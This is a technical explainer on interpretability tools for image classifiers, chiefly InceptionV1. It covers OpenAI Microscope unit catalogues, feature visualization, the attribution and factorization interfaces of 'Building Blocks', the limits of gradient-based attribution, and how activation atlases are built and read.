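# OpenAI Microscope, activation atlases and the unit-by-unit cataloguing of vision models

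## What are these catalogues, and what must a reader know to use them?

A catalogue of a vision model is a collection of web pages that shows the detectors inside an image-recognition network one at a time. The best-known example is OpenAI Microscope, which opened in April 2020. Activation atlases, which researchers at Google and OpenAI introduced in 2019, are similar, but an atlas puts a whole layer of a network on one map instead of giving each detector its own page. Both are attempts to find out what the millions of numbers inside a network compute, since training sets those numbers automatically and the finished network's test score doesn't show what they do.

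One example is the entry for detector 143 in block mixed4a of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. The detector is usually written 4a:143. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows two kinds of picture for it. The first is a synthetic image, generated by a program to make the detector respond as strongly as possible, which looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and edges that curve downward. The second is a set of real photographs that also activate the detector, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Someone who saw only the first synthetic image would probably call 4a:143 a dog-head detector, but the spoon photograph suggests that it responds to fur texture. Further synthetic images, some without eyes and one with upward curves, support that reading.

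Newer catalogues keep the same layout. Akanksha Devkar's *Inception V1 Microscope* (2026), on Hugging Face, has one page per detector. A typical page, *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows one large synthetic image, then the ten photographs with the strongest responses in order, each with a crop of the region that triggered the detector. Devkar cautions there that the pictures are "interpretability evidence, not definitive semantic labels".

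### From an image to activations

InceptionV1 takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. It is a convolutional network, which means that it consists of layers and that each layer runs a fixed list of detectors at every position of a grid. A detector is a small array of weights. At each position it multiplies the numbers in the surrounding patch of the previous layer by its weights and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, that is the output; if not, the output is zero. In symbols, the response of detector $k$ at position $(x, y)$ is

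$$a_{x,y,k} = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{i,j,c} w_{i,j,c,k}\; p_{x+i,\,y+j,\,c}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the output of the previous layer, $i$ and $j$ run over the patch, $c$ runs over the previous layer's detectors, and $b_k$ is a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$. No engineer decides that detector 143 should respond to fur.

A unit, technically called a "channel", is one such detector, applied at every position with the same weights. Many papers use "neuron" for the whole channel, while others reserve that word for a channel at one particular position. When Microscope launched, Synced (2020) quoted OpenAI's description of its "units" as "roughly analogous to neurons".

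The output of a layer is a three-dimensional block of numbers called activations. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture it as a cube with two axes for position in the image and a third for the unit. The activations of one unit across all positions form a heat map of where in the image that unit fired. If you instead pick one position and read off every unit, you get an activation vector, which lists how strongly each unit fired there.

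The network runs the same units on every patch of the image, so each position has its own activation vector. Block 4c has a grid of 14 by 14 positions and 512 units, so a single photograph produces 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each, or about 100,000 activations. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, the vector over the dog's back and the vector over the sand may have little in common. A catalogue like Microscope has an entry for each unit, while the atlases in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) map activation vectors, so they show combinations of units that fire together.

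### ImageNet and the blocks of InceptionV1

The network learned from the part of ImageNet used for a yearly competition. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they assembled it. They queried image search engines for each category in several languages, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed that category. This produced 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class. A manual check of 1,500 test images found only five labelling errors, but each photograph has exactly one label, whatever else is in the frame. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, many of which the organisers added for the 2012 contest to test fine distinctions. Readers who browse InceptionV1 will see a lot of fur, probably largely because of this choice of classes.

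*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet, and an entry built from it won that year's classification task. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image, and its five best guesses missed the correct class for 6.67% of images. A single network with a single crop, which is closer to what the catalogues depict, had an error of 10.07% on the same measure.

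The network has three ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine blocks, named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block applies detectors of different sizes to the same input in parallel. Some cover a single grid position, some a 3 by 3 patch and some a 5 by 5 patch. Another group works on a pooled copy of the input, in which each value is the largest in its neighbourhood. The block then stacks the outputs of these four branches. For example, the 512 units of mixed4c are 128, 256, 64 and 64 units from the four branches. Between some blocks, a further pooling step halves the width and height of the grid, so deeper units cover more of the photograph.

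The sizes in the table below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the examples come from Ludwig Schubert's *Feature Visualization — Appendix* (2017), which shows every unit of the nine blocks.

| Block | Grid | Units | What some of its units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | simple textures |
| 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | more complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | dog eyes, bookshelves, birds |
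| 4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | billiard balls, trees in front of sky and ground |
| 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | turtle shells, sombreros together with satellite dishes |
| 5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | hard to name; the images are mostly collages |

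The appendix recommends starting with 4c, which is still good advice. From 4d on, more units respond to several unrelated things, and the units of 5b are the hardest to name even though they come directly before the final classification.

In the final step, the network averages each 5b unit over its 49 positions, and a last layer turns the resulting 1,024 numbers into 1,000 scores, one per class. The softmax function then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one.

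The nine blocks have 5,488 units, and the three earlier layers bring the total to 5,808. Devkar's catalogue lists 5,804. Several versions of InceptionV1 are in circulation, which may explain the four missing units and is a reason to check which version a catalogue depicts before looking up a unit by number.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues say that they used GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and that they did not know why. Findings from this network may therefore be tidier than those from an arbitrary classifier.

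### How a program makes the synthetic image

The technique is called feature visualization. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as the reverse of training, which changes the weights while the images stay fixed. To visualize a chosen unit, the program keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

1. It fills an image with random noise.
2. It runs the image through the network and reads the unit's response, normally across all positions of the grid.
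3. It computes the gradient of that response with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, how much a small increase would raise or lower the response.
4. It changes the whole image slightly in the direction that raises the response, and goes back to step 2.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeated this loop 2,560 times per image.

This procedure alone doesn't work, because the image fills with fine, high-frequency specks that excite the unit strongly but don't look like anything recognizable. These patterns seem to be related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand where the specks come from, but part of the cause seems to be the steps at which the network shrinks its grid, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

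The solution is regularization, meaning any extra constraint that pushes the image towards something more natural. Their main constraint was to disturb the image at random before every step. They padded it by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by at most 5%, rotated it by at most 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding away. A speck that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the grid loses its effect after these changes. An eye or a patch of fur still excites the unit after a small shift, so it stays in the image and grows.

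Other constraints also have drawbacks. Blurring the image at each step suppresses noise but also real sharp edges. A second network that has learned what photographs look like can make the results almost photorealistic, but it is then unclear whether a detail came from the unit or from the second network. The 2017 images also depend on a change of coordinates, in which the program adjusts waves of different frequencies, scaled to equal strength, instead of single pixels, and separates colours that usually occur together. This doesn't change which peaks the program could reach, but it changes the direction of steepest ascent and greatly reduces noise along the way. "Feature Visualization" leaves open whether the change only speeds up the climb or also affects which peak the program ends on.

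So a catalogue image is a joint product of the unit and the recipe. Its smoothness comes largely from the recipe, and two catalogues with different settings can show the same unit differently. (How much such images help a person to predict what a unit will do is an experimental question, and researchers have since run the experiments.)

A single image can also show only some of what a unit responds to, so the program can generate several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. The measure of resemblance comes from work on copying artistic style. For each image, the program records which units of a layer fire together, and it penalises images whose records are alike. This method produced the eyeless versions of 4a:143 and, for unit 5a:9, several different kinds of ball. However, the penalty can also add irrelevant details, often stray eyes.

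The same procedure works for targets other than a single unit. It can raise a class's logit or push the activations at one position towards a chosen activation vector, and the atlas depends on the latter.

### Dataset examples

The real photographs on a catalogue page are called dataset examples, and producing them takes no optimization. A program runs a large set of images through the network, records how strongly the unit responds to each, and keeps the images with the strongest responses, often cropped to the part the unit responded to.

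Catalogues print both photographs and synthetic images because the two have different weaknesses. Photographs contain coincidences, so if a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, a reader can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. A synthetic image can help, since everything in it is there because it made the unit fire more, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In*. But it may never reveal a second, unrelated trigger that photographs can show, as in the small case of the spoon. *Zoom In* treats the combination as quite strong evidence about a unit, but uses five further tests on the units that matter most to its argument.

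Most catalogues show only the images that activate a unit most strongly, which can mislead. A unit might respond very strongly to one kind of thing and moderately to many others, but a page with its ten top photographs would show only the first. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) avoids this by dividing the range from zero to the unit's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and drawing photographs at random from each. Ordinary catalogue pages also omit anything that the image collection does not contain.

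For everyday use, it is safest to treat the synthetic image as a label for the unit. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families and compared the image to a variable name in a computer program. It is much easier to remember than a number, but it is not meant to describe everything the unit does.

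### A short chronology

Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert worked on each of these projects up to the launch of Microscope, first at Google and then at OpenAI.

- 7 November 2017: *Feature Visualization* appeared in Distill, an online journal for machine-learning research. Its appendix let readers look through all units of blocks 3a to 5b.
- 6 March 2018: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined feature visualization with other techniques, to explain how a network arrives at its answer for one image. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in Google's announcement of the article, also released Lucid, the code library for making such images.
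- 6 March 2019: Carter, Armstrong and colleagues published the activation atlas, to give an overview of a layer across a million images.
- April 2020: OpenAI launched Microscope, which covered several vision models and gave every unit its own link, so that a researcher could check a colleague's claim about a unit within seconds.
- 2021: OpenAI added pages for CLIP, its model that matches images with captions, to open that model's units to the same inspection.
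- OpenAI has since retired Microscope.

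## How did Building Blocks make the activations of one image readable?

A catalogue page shows what a unit responds to in general, but not whether the unit fired on a particular photograph or whether its firing affected the class the network chose. Olah and Satyanarayan said this was the main thing missing from their group's 2017 work on feature visualization, and they tried to supply it in their 2018 article on the "building blocks" of interpretability.

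Building Blocks argues that researchers had developed several useful techniques separately, and that each becomes much more useful when combined with the others. Attribution estimates how much an activation raised or lowered a class's logit. Alone, it produces statements like "unit 538 added 1.2 to the score for Labrador retriever", which help only if the reader knows what unit 538 detects. A feature visualization can show what the unit detects, but it is the same picture for every photograph. A layer also has far too many activations per photograph to read, so the interface needs a way to group them.

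One example image is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, and the classes to explain are "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat".

### Pictures in place of unit numbers

The simplest interface is the semantic dictionary. When the reader points at a position in the photograph, the program takes the activation vector there, sorts the units by how strongly they fired, and shows the strongest ones as feature visualizations instead of numbers. So "neuron 538 fired a little bit" becomes "the floppy ear detector fired", in the words of Olah and Satyanarayan. This takes little computation, because a program can draw each unit's picture once and reuse it for every photograph.

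Building Blocks labels units with pictures instead of words because words can be too coarse. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear units, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ear is and in what surrounds it, and a verbal label would merge them. Other patterns are familiar but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. But a dictionary of pictures works only if a unit means roughly the same thing in every photograph, and Olah and Satyanarayan had already found units that respond to both cats and cars.

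A semantic dictionary describes one position at a time. The activation grid covers the whole photograph with one picture per position, which the program optimizes to match the entire activation vector there. The grid for block 4d has 196 pictures. Together, in their original places, they form a rough reconstruction of the puppy and kitten in terms of what the layer detected. Grids for successive layers show edges first, then textures, and later ears, snouts and legs.

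Some of the grid's tidiness comes from how the program draws it. *Activation Grids*, a code notebook that accompanies the article, first makes the 196 pictures independently, and the result is somewhat incoherent, with some dog snouts facing left and others right. The improved version sorts the activation vectors into six overlapping groups and builds each picture partly from settings shared with similar vectors. Each picture also has its own full set of settings, so it could still turn into anything, but similar solutions are easier to reach. A reader therefore can't conclude much from how well neighbouring cells match.

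The pictures also don't show how strongly the units fired, since a weak activation vector can produce as vivid an image as a strong one. Building Blocks therefore scales the area of each cell by the length of its vector.

### Which activations counted towards the class

Neither interface shows which detections mattered. For that, Olah and Satyanarayan use a simple linear estimate. If $\mathbf{a}_{x,y}$ is the activation vector at position $(x, y)$, its attribution to class $c$ is

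$$\mathbf{a}_{x,y} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{a}_{x,y}} \text{logit}_c = \sum_k a_{x,y,k}\, \frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_c}{\partial a_{x,y,k}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as a unit's activation increases. Multiplying it by the unit's activation estimates how much the logit would change if the activation went from zero to its current value.

Suppose a layer has three units, with activations (2, 0, 3) and gradient (0.5, 1, −0.2) at one position. The contributions are 2 × 0.5 = 1, 0 × 1 = 0 and 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6, so this position adds an estimated 0.4 to the logit. The third unit fired most strongly, but its contribution is negative. The second has the steepest gradient, but its contribution is zero because it didn't fire. The estimate therefore covers only evidence that was present. If a dog faces away from the camera and the network fails to recognize it because no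 snout unit fired, the snout units will all have an attribution of zero.

Now add a second position, B, with activations (1, 4, 0) and gradient (−1, 0.5, 2):

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum for the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Position B | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum for the unit | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

Summing along the rows gives spatial attribution, or how much each place in the image mattered. The interface computes this for all 1,000 classes, compresses the result into colours and lays them over the activation grid. When the reader points at a cell, the interface lists the classes the cell supports most. It can also show which positions in an earlier hidden layer contributed to a chosen position in a later one.

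This differs from a saliency map, the usual heat map of important pixels. A pixel's value changes with brightness or contrast and means little without its neighbours, so Olah and Satyanarayan doubt that pixels are the right things to credit. They prefer to ask whether a recognisable feature, such as the floppy ear, mattered.

Summing down the columns gives channel attribution, or how much each unit mattered. For the puppy and kitten, the interface shows the units in layer 4d that contributed most to either class, with their pictures and their estimated effect on both logits. Pointing at a unit shows a heat map of where it fired.

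Both sums lose information. In the table, unit 1 has a total of zero, although it helped the class at one position and hurt it at the other. Such cancellation seems to happen in practice. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured the contributions of units in ResNet-50, a later image classifier, on 50,000 photographs. In the earlier layers, units with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too, so summing over positions would cancel much of what those units did. The two were less correlated in later layers.

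Building Blocks also alters the gradient it uses for spatial attribution. At InceptionV1's pooling steps, the true gradient flows entirely to the largest value in each neighbourhood, which produces a noisy map. Building Blocks instead spreads the gradient over the neighbourhood in proportion to activation, and cancels its checkerboard pattern. The resulting map is easier to read but no longer shows the exact gradient.

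### Where the linear estimate goes wrong

From block 5b to the logits, the network only averages and takes weighted sums, so the estimate is exact apart from a constant. From 4d, the signal passes through three more blocks, where many units can switch on or off. The gradient describes how the network behaves very close to the current activations, and the estimate assumes that this behavior stays the same as the activations fall to zero.

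One resulting error is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the input is responsible for the whole output of 1, but the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit. Saturation can also cause errors where the function isn't completely flat. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a feature raises the output by 0.993 and gets a credit of 0.034.

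The estimate can also overshoot. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a unit that has an effect only above a threshold. If the output is $\max(y - 1, 0)$ and $y$ is 1.1, the output is 0.1. The gradient is 1, so the estimate is $1 \times 1.1 = 1.1$, eleven times the actual effect.

Interactions between units make credit harder to assign, because the right answer may be unclear. If an output equals the smaller of two activations, 1 and 3, the linear estimate gives all the credit to the first, since a small change in the second doesn't affect the output. But the output would be zero without the second. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that another established method splits the credit equally, and that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. The answer depends on the path one imagines the activations taking as they grow from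 zero.

A common repair for the first two errors is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. It averages the gradient over a series of points between a baseline and the actual values. For a hidden layer with activations $\mathbf{a}$ and a baseline of zero, the attributions are

$$\mathbf{a} \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha\, \mathbf{a})\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the rest of the network and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it should be. The attributions always add up to the change in output. They still depend on the choice of baseline and path, so integration doesn't settle the case of the two activations.

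Two months after the Building Blocks article appeared, Dhamdhere and colleagues tested its simple estimate, activation times gradient, on InceptionV1. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten units ranked highest by a given measure, switched them off one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of the top class fell. Activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92 with the fall, compared with 0.79 for their own measure, a version of integrated gradients for hidden units, and 0.07 for activation alone.

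The 0.92 makes activation times gradient look better than it is, as they acknowledge, because switching off a single unit is very close to what a gradient measures. In a second test, they used each measure to choose a few units and trained a small classifier on them to tell five ImageNet classes apart. With five units, average accuracy was 69% for their measure, 57% for activation times gradient and 47% for activation alone. With twenty units, the first two were nearly level, at 88% and 84%. Activation times gradient is therefore probably adequate for finding which units mattered in a given photograph on this network, but less good at finding the few units that characterise a class. The 0.07 shows a limitation of semantic dictionaries, which put the units that fired hardest first. That order is almost no guide to which units decided the outcome.

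Olah and Satyanarayan wrote that there was no clearly right method of attribution, that many current techniques looked unreliable, and that one might wonder whether the whole idea is flawed, since outputs can depend on interactions. They argued that attribution between adjacent layers is still well-founded because the mapping there is nearly linear. They also said that attribution from high-level features to the output had been much more consistent in their experience than attribution to pixels, but gave no measurements for this.

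The unreliability result they had in mind concerns input pixels. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data that had no effect on the model, and numerous methods then gave misleading attributions. This failure should not carry over to hidden layers, because a network that compensates for the shift in its first layer has the same activations as before. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) seems more relevant to interfaces as attractive as these. It found that some saliency methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data, and that judging maps by eye can mislead.

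Changing the attribution method may help less than one would hope. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, any method that meets several common requirements equals gradient times input plus a remainder. Researchers still use the linear approximation, including on language models, where it is called attribution patching. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two classes of failure in attribution patching.

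### Six groups in place of hundreds of units

Block 4d has 528 units at 196 positions, which makes 103,488 activations. Many of them rise and fall together, and many are close to zero, so a much shorter description can preserve most of the content. Olah and Satyanarayan find one by matrix factorization. They write the activations as a table $A$ with one row per position and one column per unit, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables. With six groups, this is

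$$A \approx S\,C, \qquad S:\ 196 \times 6, \qquad C:\ 6 \times 528$$

Each row of $C$ lists how much of every unit belongs to one group. Each column of $S$ is a heat map of where in the photograph that group is active. Together, the two tables hold 4,344 numbers, about 4% as many as the original activations. The program then makes a feature visualization for each row of $C$, and the reader sees six pictures with six coloured regions.

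The factorization is non-negative, which means that neither table can contain numbers below zero, so one group can't cancel part of another. This makes the approximation less efficient, but in the researchers' experience it also makes the groups more independent and more meaningful.

Attribution works for groups too, because the linear estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its parts. A run of the published code on the puppy and kitten, with six groups at 4d, gives these estimated effects on the two logits:

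| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | −2.1 | 0.8 |

Nearly all the support for the dog comes from groups 1 and 2, while groups 5 and 6 support the cat. A person can understand this within seconds, but couldn't do the same with 528 separate units.

The six groups don't reproduce the activations exactly. Standard factorization minimises the squared error, so it gives priority to large activations. A unit that fires weakly but has a steep gradient can be missing from the summary even though it changed the result. The number of groups is also a choice, and a different number can merge or split the regions.

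Olah and Satyanarayan suggest factorizing the attributions instead when the aim is to explain a decision. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision*, using integrated gradients on a network that plays CoinRun, a simple video game. With few groups, attributions usually picked out more relevant objects than activations did. But in frames where the network's output was extreme, a significant part of the attribution often lay outside all the groups, and they had to display it as a separate "residual". In one such frame, the network apparently mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw. Unusual frames have little influence on the groups, so this kind of summary may be least complete for the frames that someone looking for errors most wants to see.

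### One photograph at a time

Olah and Satyanarayan also wanted a systematic way to invent more interfaces. They described an interface as a set of elements, each with a content, such as activations or attributions, and a style, such as feature visualizations or an ordinary chart. The designer also chooses which layers to show and whether to divide them by position, by unit, by group or into single activations. Operations such as filtering connect the elements. For example, the interface comparing "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" draws the units of layer 4d as feature visualizations, filters them by attribution to the two classes, and adds a heat map when the reader points at one. Describing an interface this way makes it easy to see possible variations, such as replacing the units with groups.

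Each of these displays starts from a single photograph. They can show that a floppy ear supported "Labrador retriever" in this picture, but not whether it usually does, or what the layer would detect in a photograph of a harbour. The program also computes new groups for each image, so they don't carry over from one to the next. A reader could go through many photographs, but would have to remember and compare the results unaided. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares this to inspecting one tree at a time when one wants a map of the forest. The atlas uses the activation grid's method of turning an activation vector into a picture, and applies it to vectors from a million photographs.

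## How is an activation atlas made, and what does it show?

A network rarely uses one unit in isolation, which limits what a reader can learn from a catalogue of single units. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares units to letters. The 26 letters are enough to write any English word, but a list of common words is a much better guide to what people express in English. A layer's 512 units could combine in an enormous number of ways, most of which probably never occur. The atlas therefore starts from combinations that occurred when the network processed real photographs.

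An earlier map, made by Andrej Karpathy in 2014, arranged photographs on a plane so that those with similar activations were close together. It shows which photographs the network treats as alike, but the viewer has to guess what they have in common. Carter and colleagues kept the arrangement but replaced the photographs with synthetic images of the activations.

### From a million photographs to a map

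1. A program runs one million ImageNet training images, chosen at random, through InceptionV1 up to the layer of interest.
2. From each image it keeps the activation vector at one random position. It avoids the edges of the grid, where boundary effects distort the activations. For mixed4c, this gives a million vectors of 512 numbers each.
3. A layout algorithm, UMAP or t-SNE, gives every vector a point on a plane, so that similar vectors usually end up close together.
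4. The program lays a grid over the plane and averages the vectors in each cell.
5. It optimizes one image for each average, much as the activation grid in Building Blocks does for a single photograph. It can also scale the image by the number of vectors in the cell.
6. It computes each vector's attribution to each of the 1,000 classes, as in Building Blocks. It then averages these attributions within the cell and labels the cell with the class that comes out highest.

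The whole process takes between several minutes and several hours.

A cell's label names the class whose logit the cell's activations raised most, on average over all the photographs they came from. A cell labelled "doormat" may therefore contain no activations from photographs of doormats. In early layers these averages are very small and the top class is fairly arbitrary, because a simple texture without its surroundings is weak evidence for any class.

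Averaging can also create an activation vector that no photograph produced. If one vector in a cell is (10, 0) and another is (0, 10), their average is (5, 5), in which both units fire together although they did not in either original. This does little harm if the vectors in a cell are alike, so the quality of each picture depends on how well the layout groups similar vectors.

### The objective for each picture

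When the target is a whole activation vector $v$ instead of a single unit, the program needs a score for how well the activations $h$ of the current image match $v$. The simplest choice is the dot product $h \cdot v$, but the program can raise the dot product by making $h$ very long in roughly the right direction. The cosine of the angle between $h$ and $v$ has the opposite fault. As Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, point out, an image can have a perfect cosine while barely activating the network. Carter and colleagues multiplied the two:

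$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\,\cos^n(h, v)$$

Take the target $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and three candidate images:

| Activations $h$ | Dot product | Cosine | Score with $n = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |
| (6, 8) | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| (0.03, 0.04) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The dot product alone gives (20, 0) the higher score, even though the second unit, the larger component of the target, isn't firing. With $n = 1$, (6, 8) scores higher because it points in exactly the same direction as the target. A larger $n$ makes direction matter more. With $n = 4$, the score for (20, 0) drops to about 7.8, while the score for (6, 8) stays at 50.

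An odd $n$ can cause trouble if activations may be negative. At $n = 1$ the numerator is a square, so $(-3, -4)$ gets the same score as $(3, 4)$. Hamblin and colleagues used $n = 2$ in their experiment with human participants so that the signs would not cancel. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), which reuses the atlas method, gives a version with the angle term raised to the fourth power and kept at or above 0.1. The floor prevents the same problem. It probably also helps at the start, when the image is still noise and its cosine with the target may be close to zero. The fourth power of such a cosine gives the optimizer almost no gradient, but with the floor the dot product can still guide it.

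Carter and colleagues also "whiten" the activations. Some units vary much more than others, and many vary together, so the cloud of vectors is stretched in certain directions. Whitening rescales the space to undo this stretching. It improved the pictures, but the researchers did not fully understand why.

### What UMAP and t-SNE preserve

No arrangement on a plane can reproduce all the distances among a million points in 512 dimensions, so both algorithms prioritise keeping close neighbours together.

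t-SNE first converts distances into similarities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between vectors $i$ and $j$, the similarity of $j$ to $i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The program sets it so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, whether it lies in a crowded region or a sparse one. After making the similarities symmetric, the program computes similarities $q_{ij}$ between the points on the plane, using a formula that falls off more slowly with distance. It then moves the points to reduce

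$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each pair is weighted by $p_{ij}$, so placing two near neighbours far apart increases the sum a lot. A pair that was already distant has a weight close to zero, so the sum hardly depends on whether it was fairly or extremely distant.

UMAP also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, derived what its optimization does in practice and found that this differs from the published description. The similarities UMAP reproduces encode only the graph of shared nearest neighbours, meaning which vectors are close to which. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) concludes that neither algorithm distinguishes well between far points and farther ones, so neither necessarily preserves the large-scale arrangement.

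That arrangement may depend mostly on where the points started. According to *SQuadMDS* (2022), two runs of t-SNE or UMAP from different random starts will very likely have different global structures. An atlas with animals in one corner and text in the opposite one therefore doesn't show that the network treats them as opposites. According to the UMAP documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, UMAP keeps more global structure than t-SNE but doesn't preserve density well. The size of an atlas cell is therefore only a rough guide to how common its contents are.

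### A tour of the map

The atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, shows animal heads at the top left. They consist of generic mammal parts, such as eyes, fur and noses, with only some differences between kinds of animal. Below them are fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on different types of ground, and then ground without animals. The labels there include "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant". The scenery then changes from sand and rock to beaches and then to open water.

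In the watery region, the labels "starfish" and "stingray" are mixed with "lakeside" and "hippopotamus", although the pictures contain no animals. Water itself seems to count as evidence for animals that live in it, and the layer doesn't clearly separate lakes from seas.

Many kinds of text appear on the other side of the map, and they can support labels such as "menu" or "book jacket". A large region of people lies above the text. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so its labels are for things people use, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". The list of classes alone might not lead someone to expect so many detectors for people. The skin colour in these pictures is quite uniform, and Carter and colleagues suspect this reflects the training photographs.

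They also traced curved paths across the map. The pictures along one path change from a single person to a crowd, and those along another change from water to beach to rocky cliffs. A path through the plants seems to follow how blurred the foliage is, which might help the network estimate size, since close-ups of insects tend to have blurred backgrounds. But they drew these paths on the finished layout and did not know what the paths look like in the original 512 dimensions.

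### How the maps change with depth

Atlases of successive layers show concepts becoming more specific. The cells that support "cabbage" contain nonspecific textures in mixed3b, leaves that could belong to any plant in mixed4c, and leaves curled into a ball in mixed5b. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people are separate, with some fruit and other food between them, and by mixed4e the map has many small "peninsulas". Text and pattern detectors that appear in mixed4b seem to help mixed5a distinguish menus from crossword puzzles and rulers.

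Some concepts also merge. In mixed4c, sand and water occupy different cells, both of which strongly support "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single cell shows both. Carter and colleagues interpret this as a new concept formed from two old ones. That is plausible, but a unit in mixed5b also covers much more of the photograph, so one vector from a beach scene will often reflect both sand and water. Averaging within a cell could have the same effect, and the pictures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

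To study the class "fireboat", Carter and colleagues faded each cell of the full atlas according to how much it contributed to that class. Cells that contributed nothing or counted against it became invisible. In mixed4d, three main clusters remained, showing windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so windows alone can't distinguish the two. Water favours "fireboat", and buildings in the background favour "streetcar".

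This gives a good idea of what to look for in mixed4d, but it is weaker evidence about how the network combines the parts. Attribution from mixed4d is only approximate, and Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the cells they compared. The equation also implies that the three parts add up, but the later layers may respond to particular combinations of them.

### Atlases for a single class

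To make a class activation atlas, the program discards the irrelevant vectors instead of fading irrelevant cells, then computes a new layout from the rest. Carter and colleagues generally got better results for these atlases with t-SNE than with UMAP, and suspected this was because the data are much sparser.

The contents of a class's atlas depend on how the program selects the vectors. Filtering by rank keeps a vector only if the chosen class is the one it supports most. This includes weak evidence such as typical backgrounds, but leaves out things that often accompany the class and support another class more. Suppose a fish vector adds 2.0 to the logit of a fish class and 1.5 to "snorkel". Filtering by rank would remove it from the "snorkel" atlas, although 1.5 may be more than most of the remaining vectors contribute. Filtering by magnitude keeps vectors with a large effect on the class,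 even if they support another class more. It would keep the fish vector, but could lose a background vector that adds only 0.1. The program can also combine the two filters.

Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives several examples. The atlas for "red fox" contains pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds. The one for "ibex" contains horns, brown fur and rocky hillsides. The one for "artichoke" contains purple flowers, presumably because the training photographs include artichokes in bloom.

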